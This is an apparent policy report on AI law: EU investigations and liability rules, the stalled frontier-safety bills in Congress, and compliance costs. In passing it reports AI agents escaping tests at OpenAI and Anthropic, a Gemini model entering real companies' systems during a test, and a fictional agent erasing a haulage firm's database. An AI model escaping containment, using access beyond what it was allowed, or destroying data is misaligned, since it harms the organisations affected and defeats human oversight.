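The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data, which means much of the early enforcement concerned copyright rather than catastrophic risk.

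After agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission asked each company in October how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the company had changed its risk assessments. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

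These requests have more legal force than the letters that members of Congress sent OpenAI. The act lets the Commission require documents from a provider without needing a committee chair to agree to a subpoena. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

It is less clear that the companies broke the law. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in a test. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during the test phase but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. That reading is doubtful, because when an agent escapes, nobody has put it on the market.

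The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. Bloomberg's sources likewise suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that a general duty can't override a specific exemption, and no court has yet settled the question. If the exemption prevails, Europe's law has much the same gap as the American kill switch bill, which excludes incidents during structured testing.

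Other developers could face the same question. Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

### Software becomes a product

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, not to victims. For compensation, the EU relies mainly on the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, four months after the AI Act. The AI Act applies directly throughout the EU, but the 27 member states must write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026.

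Liability under the directive is strict, so a claimant has to prove only that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider whether a product continues to learn after sale, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

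Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that e-books and media content don't count. Treating software as a product settles by statute the main question Judge Conway faced over Character.AI, which was whether an app can be a product. European courts may still have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful reply is a defect in the software or just content.

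A manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale if one of its own updates, or its failure to supply a necessary security update, caused the defect. Its liability isn't reduced because a hacker exploited a weakness in the product.

The directive's rules on evidence may matter most for AI. If a claimant presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that she can understand. American plaintiffs are used to this, but many European courts have traditionally offered much less. In some circumstances the court must then presume part of her case, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

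- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It can presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

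The last presumption seems well suited to AI, because parents who say that a chatbot drove their child to self-harm could probably never explain why the model gave the replies it did. It helps more in some countries than in others. Many continental courts normally require something close to certainty, so having to show only a likelihood substantially helps claimants. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little there. Finland and Sweden are drafting rules with a lower bar than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) questions whether the directive allows that.

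A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Frontier developers may rely on this defence often, because their tests can rule out so little. The directive lets countries restrict or drop the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany mostly keeps it.

### Who is left out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or the loss of property or data that they don't use solely for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses for its user.

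A claim by Harrow Freight, the fictional haulage company whose booking database Oxbow's agent erased, would fail for three reasons: Harrow is a company, it used the data for business, and Oxbow had not put the agent on the market. The AI LEAD Act in the US Senate might also exclude Harrow because it is a company.

The directive also doesn't cover products that went on the market before 9 December 2026, which stay under the 1985 rules, whereas the AI LEAD Act would apply even to harm that occurred before it became law.

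Many countries will probably miss the deadline. By Reed Smith's count, less than four months before it, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany has since finished, publishing its law on 27 October. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, although its government had indicated that it would be on time. In a country that is late, victims generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. They may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but that is slow and uncertain.

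Under Germany's product liability law, a judge can protect trade secrets by having an expert examine confidential material such as source code or training data, and by at first letting only the other side's lawyers see it, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and regulators that aren't parties to the case. The German parliament asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for foreign manufacturers' European representatives, who can be liable in the manufacturer's place. Such insurance would help people harmed by a Chinese or American model whose developer won't pay.

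The EU passed the AI Act before the new liability rules, but the liability rules will apply to most high-risk systems a year before the Act's safety duties do. This weakens the presumption that depends on breaking a safety rule. If the job-ranking company skips a step that the AI Act will require from December 2027, a claimant can't treat that as a breach before then.

### The liability law that Europe dropped

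The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to cover claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves to national law, mostly those based on fault, such as negligence. It would have made fault easier to prove rather than create strict liability. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a breach of duty if a company refused.

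The proposed directive would also have made causation easier to prove. Suppose the provider of the job-ranking software fails to check its training data for bias, and the software rejects a qualified woman. She has no physical injury or damaged property, so the Product Liability Directive would not help her. Under the proposed directive, she would have had to prove that the provider broke a duty meant to prevent such harm, that this was reasonably likely to have influenced the software's output, and that she missed out on the job because of that output. The court would then normally have presumed that the missing check led to the rejection, which is the hardest link to prove. Businesses could have used the same rules, so a company like Harrow might have benefited in countries whose law compensates its kind of loss.

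The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes this as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave the European Parliament a different reason in October 2026, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Both explanations are probably true, since the governments' resistance left the proposal little chance of passing and the new emphasis on competitiveness gave the Commission a reason to drop it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, suspects American pressure and urged the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump.

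Socialists and Greens now want an AI liability law, and van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development, which would address cases like the Hugging Face breach. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, has pointed out that the act provides no general right to compensation. The centre-right is also divided, and Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime with compulsory testing and liability rules.

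Kokalari's answer shows that once a legislature has passed safety duties, opponents of a liability law can cite them as a reason not to pass it, even though the two serve different purposes. Síkela also pointed to the AI Act when he defended the withdrawal. The revised Product Liability Directive probably passed partly because it updates a familiar law that applies to every kind of product, and didn't require governments to agree on special rules for AI.

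Italy has gone ahead alone with Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. The decree gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The first two closely resemble measures the European Commission withdrew. If other countries pass different versions, companies may come to want a single European law after all.

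### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor it for safety incidents. A government decree defines these systems partly by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and lending, must arrange human oversight and be able to explain how the system reaches its results. The act encourages certification but doesn't generally require it.

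South Korea, like the EU, legislated on safety before liability. The act's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. A fine that small would matter little to a frontier developer, so compliance with the safety duties depends largely on goodwill. The act doesn't create a right to compensation, and South Korea's product liability law covers manufactured movable goods, so someone harmed by a chatbot would first have to argue that software qualifies.

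Britain's Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers have not introduced a bill, and their AI update of 7 September 2026 does not list one. A week after that update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. For now, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers, much as CAISI does in the United States.

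Liability reform has moved further. On 8 October the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law, proposed applying strict product liability, currently governed by a 1987 statute, to software and AI systems. According to The Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), the proposals go beyond the EU's directive by expressly naming social media features, such as recommendation algorithms and infinite scroll, as possible products.

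The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Ministers will then decide whether to legislate. Even if they accept every recommendation, British consumers will get these rights well after most Europeans do, although British companies that sell software in the EU will have to comply with the European rules much sooner.

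## Why has Congress passed so little?

Congress has held three years of hearings without passing a frontier safety law, mainly because President Trump resists strict duties on AI companies and legislators can't agree on how a federal law should affect state laws. Overlapping committees and an election-year calendar also slowed the bills, but in the same months Congress passed a nearly 500-page energy bill that faced similar obstacles and had Trump's support.

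### From one draft to a dozen bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for comment on 4 June 2026. The bill combined rules for frontier developers with sections on fraud, free speech, teacher training, layoff notices, cybersecurity and liquid cooling.

The House refers a bill to every committee with authority over part of it. The Speaker names a lead committee and can set time limits for the others, but each extra committee is another place where a bill can get stuck. Saxena reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if filed whole. In April, Obernolte and Democratic Rep. Ted Lieu had filed another broad package, the American Leadership in AI Act, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists as referred to seven committees.

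So the authors pursued the parts separately. Saxena counts 11 bills that cleared the House Science Committee, with the safety rules in a twelfth, the FRONTIER Act. At least one of the 11 dates from 2025, so it is slightly loose to describe them all as split-off parts. The committee approved ten of them on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It approved an eleventh, on international technical standards, by voice vote in July, committee records show.

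The AI bills that the House Science Committee has passed were the easy ones. The most important would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, into law, and the committee backed it unanimously. But the bill bars CAISI from regulating and from making or enforcing rules, according to the committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The other bills mostly support research, education and voluntary standards.

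Even here, members postponed the difficult questions. The CAISI bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Obernolte called "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, the figure in the June draft, then withdrew his amendment so that the sponsors could settle the amount later. Democratic Rep. Luz Rivas wanted another bill to cover data centres' effects on nearby communities, but said the majority threatened to pull the bill if she offered her amendment. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage*, Rep. Zoe Lofgren complains that Republicans barred several Democratic priorities this way. The two parties therefore agreed less than the near-unanimous votes suggest. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

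The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but it does not appear to have taken place. A review of the month by Lau and colleagues, published on 1 December, describes Trahan's rewrite of the bill but no hearing. No floor vote appears to be scheduled either. The bill is very unlikely to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, because Obernolte does not yet support the rewrite and its full text has not been published.

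### Committees and the calendar

The House Energy and Commerce Committee had other priorities. In this Congress it held 18 hearings with 81 witnesses on permits for energy projects, according to its *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing*. Obernolte and Trahan could ask for a hearing on their bill but couldn't schedule one, because neither chairs the committee.

They also had little time. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, shortly before the summer recess. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards. Republican Rep. Anna Paulina Luna had proposed a special session on AI a week earlier. Congress still went into recess, and members spent October campaigning.

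The energy bill shows that neither problem has to stop a bill from passing. Its negotiators published their compromise on 30 September, the day of the "Rogue AI" hearing. The Senate passed the bill on 19 November by 62 to 33, and the House sent it to Trump on 1 December by 249 to 176, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). The bill was controversial, since it amends several of the country's main environmental laws.

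Lawmakers had worked on the permitting reform bill for much longer than on the FRONTIER Act. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) credits negotiations throughout the two-year Congress among the chairs and senior minority members of two Senate committees, who could put their own bill on the agenda. The FRONTIER Act had no sponsor with that power and no comparable record of hearings on its text.

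### Sixty votes and one signature

The Senate's 60-vote hurdle forces the majority to negotiate before a vote, though no frontier safety bill has got far enough for the hurdle to block it directly. Senators Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, needed Democrats such as Amy Klobuchar for a bill on catastrophic risk, and when those talks stalled in September, the Senate had no bill to vote on. The hurdle doesn't explain every failure, since the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws needed only a simple majority and still failed.

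White House opposition probably matters more. When the June draft came out, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the administration as sceptical of any approach imposing strict requirements on companies. In March the White House had sent Congress its own framework for AI legislation. AP lists its aims as protecting children, stopping electricity costs from surging, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI, with no mention of catastrophic risk.

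Hindustan Times reports that Trump has spoken in favour of kill switches while warning that burdensome rules could make America lose the race with China. He has not had to veto a frontier AI bill, but Republican leaders have little reason to give floor time to one he might reject. His staff's letter against Utah's AI safety bill showed that the White House will oppose a member of its own party.

This helps explain why the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors accepted a compromise. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but wanted a bill that this Congress could pass and the president would sign, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

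### Electricity bills, children or catastrophe

Members who want an AI law often have different harms in mind. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres and 44 to 0 for another on the same problem, according to the committee's *The House Committee on Energy and Commerce Advances 17 Bills*. The June draft left out children's online safety because the committee was also considering a package on that subject, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explains. Electricity costs and children's online safety already affect voters, but most of the harm the frontier bills address hasn't happened yet.

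Opinion polls don't show which should come first. In one exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, Crowell & Moring report. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't distinguish people who fear rogue models from people who fear higher electricity bills. The same voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. In AP's September poll, which covered AI alone, 64% thought it was developing too fast, but that result doesn't show which bill Congress should pass.

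Legislators who put catastrophic risk first have backed competing bills, and support for one doesn't necessarily bring the others closer to a vote. On 21 July, Sen. Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release, two days before the FRONTIER Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Sanders–Casar ban followed in September. Rep. Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, now plans a separate bill against models that can improve themselves.

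### Preemption as the price of a deal

A federal law appeals to many Republicans and technology companies mainly because it would replace state ones. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the June draft, warned of falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Democrats could get audits and incident reports in exchange.

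Trahan has since offered less, because her planned revision would let stricter state laws stand. Keith quotes Matt Schruers, who represents large technology companies, as saying that the industry's real question is whether there will be "a harmonized national approach". Trahan's new clause wouldn't guarantee one, which may be why Obernolte hasn't signed on, although he hasn't publicly given this reason.

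### What Congress did after earlier shocks

Supporters of AI legislation often hope that one alarming incident will break the deadlock. Sometimes it does.

| Shock | What Congress passed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| July 1962: Americans learn that a sceptical federal reviewer kept thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, off the market | A requirement that drug companies prove their products work | 3 months |
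| May 2021: a ransomware attack shuts the Colonial fuel pipeline | A duty on critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks | 10 months |
| October 2023: Texas schoolgirls find that a classmate has made fake nude images of them | The Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them | 19 months |
| March 2019: a second Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Stricter rules for certifying aircraft | 21 months |
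| March 2018: the press reveals that Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users | No general privacy law in the following six years | – |

Congress passed the drug law so quickly because it had already done most of the work. Sen. Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, and his bill was before the Senate when the thalidomide story broke. The cyberattack and aircraft laws both passed as parts of large spending bills, which presidents rarely veto. Even after the cyberattack law passed, the federal cybersecurity agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules on reporting attacks.

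The Take It Down Act, which partly concerns AI, passed the House by 409 to 2. It addressed a specific wrong whose victims could describe it to senators, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Its Senate sponsors, Cruz and Klobuchar, are still trying to agree on catastrophic risk.

The privacy case looks most like frontier AI. After the Facebook revelations, Congress held well-publicised hearings with Mark Zuckerberg, and in July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bipartisan privacy bill by 53 to 2. But the bill would have overridden much of California's privacy law. Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker and a Californian, objected that it protected people less well than California's law did, and it never got a floor vote.

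These five cases suggest that a shock helps most when a bill is ready and Congress has a larger bill to attach it to, though five cases can't prove a rule and somebody else might choose a different five. Chip exports are a current test of this. After the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang broke in late October, members revised several existing bills on chip sales to China and tried to add them to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions.

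The Hugging Face breach led to many new bills but no comparable agreement. It injured nobody, which made it easier for Congress to wait.

### Lobbying and election money

Companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports on how much they spent and which subjects they raised. According to these filings, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI. Companies don't have to disclose which side they took on a bill or how much they spent lobbying on it.

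AI companies and their investors have put much more into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light national rules in place of state ones, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums were raised or donated, and the amounts the groups spent on races may differ considerably. In September Hindustan Times put the industry groups' election spending at "tens of millions of dollars". The final campaign reports, which cover the weeks around the vote, were not due until 3 December.

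There is little sign that this money influenced the results. According to the same report, the groups generally favoured one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out. A fund that backs candidates who would have won anyway can have a high success rate without changing any results, although it may gain some goodwill. If Leading the Future wanted a Congress that would leave AI alone, it doesn't seem to have got one.

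There is better evidence that executives have influence through direct access. Trump reportedly scaled back his plans for reviewing new models after technology executives called him, and California's Scott Wiener weakened SB 1047 partly to satisfy Anthropic. Neither case required a campaign donation. Hindustan Times also reports that OpenAI and other companies have at times publicly welcomed oversight while privately warning against rules they found too burdensome.

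Advocates of stricter rules spend money too, though apparently less. A new group, Irreplaceable, began a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt frontier AI development, AP reports. More than 50 organisations have asked Democratic leaders to deny committee chairs to members who take money from industry-backed political funds, Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

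Allies of the White House suspect a different sort of influence. Cruz and David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September, had coordinated with nonprofits with ties to the company's staff. The posts did not establish that he had, and Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

### The Congress that meets in January

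Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From 3 January they will decide which bills get hearings and floor votes, so Trahan won't need Obernolte to move hers through the House. Lofgren is in line to chair the Science Committee and lists AI among her priorities, but she told FedScoop that politics might make it harder than her other subjects (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*). Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House. He wants federal safety standards with independent checks and fines.

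The Democrats can't legislate alone, however. They need at least four Republican senators to end debate and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted in favour. A few Republicans, such as Josh Hawley, already support strict rules, but 11 would be hard to find. Democrats could therefore still have to accept preemption to pass a law, even though they no longer need it to get a bill through the House.

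Attaching modest safety rules to a bill that Trump wants may be a more realistic route. According to AP, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology advised Democrats to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. He added that they might find it hard to do this and still convince their voters that the law addresses all their concerns.

Some Democrats also want to bypass the committees. In September, Lieu and Rep. Bill Foster discussed a House select committee on AI with Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker. In October, Jeffries declined to rule one out. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Ruben Gallego has proposed something similar. Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both houses, but on 1 December he lost the party leadership contest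 to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a public position on the idea.

How useful a new committee would be depends on its powers. Many select committees can only investigate and make recommendations, so an AI bill would still have to go through the existing committees. Congress has sometimes given new committees more power. In 2002 the House had a select committee combine the recommendations of a dozen standing committees into one bill to create the Department of Homeland Security, and the bill became law that November. From 1946 a joint committee controlled nearly all legislation on atomic energy. It acted quickly, but critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

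The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to help write and promote AI bills, but only committees can hold markups on them. The caucus has more than two dozen members, and its three chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the kill switch bill. Its main advantage may be that it already has members from both parties who are willing to work on safety. Any bill will need support from both parties to reach Trump's desk.

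## Are safety rules for frontier AI red tape?

The state laws passed so far are cheap for the companies they cover. The available estimates are rough, but they put the cost to a large frontier developer well below 1% of its revenue. Critics have a stronger case when they doubt that the plans and reports these laws require make models safer, because nobody has measured whether they do. Critics are also right that delayed releases, or rules that reach thousands of ordinary businesses, would cost far more.

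### What compliance costs

One of the few estimates of the compliance burden of a state frontier AI law comes from a critic. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading AI models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks policymakers are too dismissive of such burdens.

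The act's heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a Californian cost study, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000, or 0.06% of $500 million. If an outside engineer worked all those hours at $395 an hour, the cost would be about 0.2% of $500 million.

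The estimate could easily be wrong. The models' figures were guesses based on the bill as it stood in June 2025, before legislators removed its audits and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The estimate also counts only hours of work, so it omits the computing that safety tests use. But even if the true cost were $5 million a year, it would be only 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

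Official estimates of the paperwork burden on frontier developers are also weak. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making them report to the government every quarter, and expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there are 15. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three business groups called the figure far too low. They may be right, although officials also overestimate. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

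The alarming percentages mostly come from Europe and concern companies other than frontier developers. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a European Commission estimate that the AI Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study for the Commission with estimates as high as 17%. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites a cost of up to €400,000 for some systems and models. A €400,000 bill would take 20% of a start-up's €2 million budget for software that ranks job applicants, but 0.02% of a developer's €2 billion budget for a frontier model.

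The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost about €0.8 million for a general-purpose model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three to five months, an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system. The group wanted stricter rules, and its estimate was based on a draft article, not the final act. It compared these costs with the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only 0.7% of the investment in the largest model, but more than 13% for the smallest.

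| Rule | Who would pay | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of AI for uses such as hiring or medical devices | 6–10% of development cost, or up to 17% |
| Draft EU article on general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations | 1.34% of investment, falling to 0.07% for the largest models |
| Federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 | At most 15 companies | 5,000 hours a year in total |
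| RAISE Act, June 2025 bill | Developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train | 1,070–2,810 hours each in the first year |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Up to 52,326 businesses | 240–360 hours each in the first year |

A rule's total cost often depends more on how many companies it covers than on the cost to each. California's economists estimated that the automated-decision rules would cost a total of $835 million in the first year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on rules about how people use AI would spread the burden across the economy. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not take into account whether a developer's customers used a model in a high-risk setting, but a law based on those settings would cover many more businesses.

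Companies not covered by the frontier laws also face some costs. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advises businesses that use frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them and to review their contracts with developers. Overlapping state laws add work too, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the example of New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois has the same deadline for most incidents, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so a developer could use the shorter deadline everywhere, but its lawyers would still have to compare three definitions of an incident. Nobody knows yet what Illinois's audits will cost, because the first are due in 2028.

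Delay could cost much more than paperwork. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, nearly five times the $283,000 estimate for a year of compliance. Customers would also lose from a late release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, suggests that users may capture most of AI's economic value. If so, a developer's accounts would greatly understate the loss. The risk of delay is an argument against mandatory approval, but not against the three state laws, which don't make developers wait for permission.

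### Do the rules protect large companies?

The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, part of an industry campaign against the RAISE Act, argues that paperwork and outside reviews favour large incumbents because small companies can least afford them. This is plausible whenever a rule costs every company about the same amount. An expense of $300,000 hardly matters to OpenAI, but a start-up could use that money to pay two engineers.

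The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18%, and the size of the average deal fell by about 40%. The study covered only the first few months, so some investors may just have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

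Some small producers left the market. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to exit and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared probably had few users. The loss of new apps is more worrying, because it is hard to predict which would have become popular.

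The market also became more concentrated, at least briefly. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU residents. Small suppliers lost the most business, so concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted longer in advertising.

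These studies are a strong argument against applying costly rules to everyone. The GDPR covers nearly any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, and even a student who publishes an app. The amended RAISE Act, by contrast, exempts companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, and its revenue threshold spares start-ups the heaviest duties. That answers most of the objection that safety rules entrench incumbents, but not all of it, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require a report from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. *SB 53 FAQs*, an advocate's guide to the bill, is therefore too reassuring about the final law when it says that small developers face no new regulation.

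Thresholds also can't control what customers do. Websites chose to drop small suppliers, and businesses might likewise start to prefer AI models whose developers have passed an audit. Small developers would have to pay for an audit that the law doesn't require, which would make it harder for them to compete, although customers might be right to want the audit.

### Why companies ask for regulation

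Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Some people are therefore suspicious when AI companies support binding rules.

Several AI industry leaders supported safety rules or slower development in 2026. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 and published a governance framework designed to match the three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him. WLRN reports that President Trump replied by asking when the leaders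 of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Companies sometimes ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its competitors complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead. Health groups supported the law too, so an incumbent's support doesn't show that a rule is bad for the public.

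The simple version of the capture theory, that strict rules mainly help rich incumbents, doesn't fit frontier AI very well. Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* notes that Meta also declined to sign the EU's code of practice. The heaviest duties in SB 315 fall on OpenAI and its largest competitors, not on start-ups.

A more careful version of this argument is harder to dismiss. OpenAI endorsed rules close to its existing practice while privately urging Congress to reject mandatory approval. A national law could also replace stricter state ones. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules includes severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), these depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. If nobody can enforce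 these measures yet, OpenAI risks little by endorsing them.

The risk of regulatory capture depends on the kind of rule. A licence like the one Altman proposed in 2023 could keep newcomers out entirely. An agreement among leading developers to slow down together could also reduce competition, even if made for good reasons. A requirement to publish a safety plan does neither. Legislators can judge each proposal by asking who would pay for it and whom it would exclude, which is easier than guessing at executives' motives.

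### Does the paperwork make models safer?

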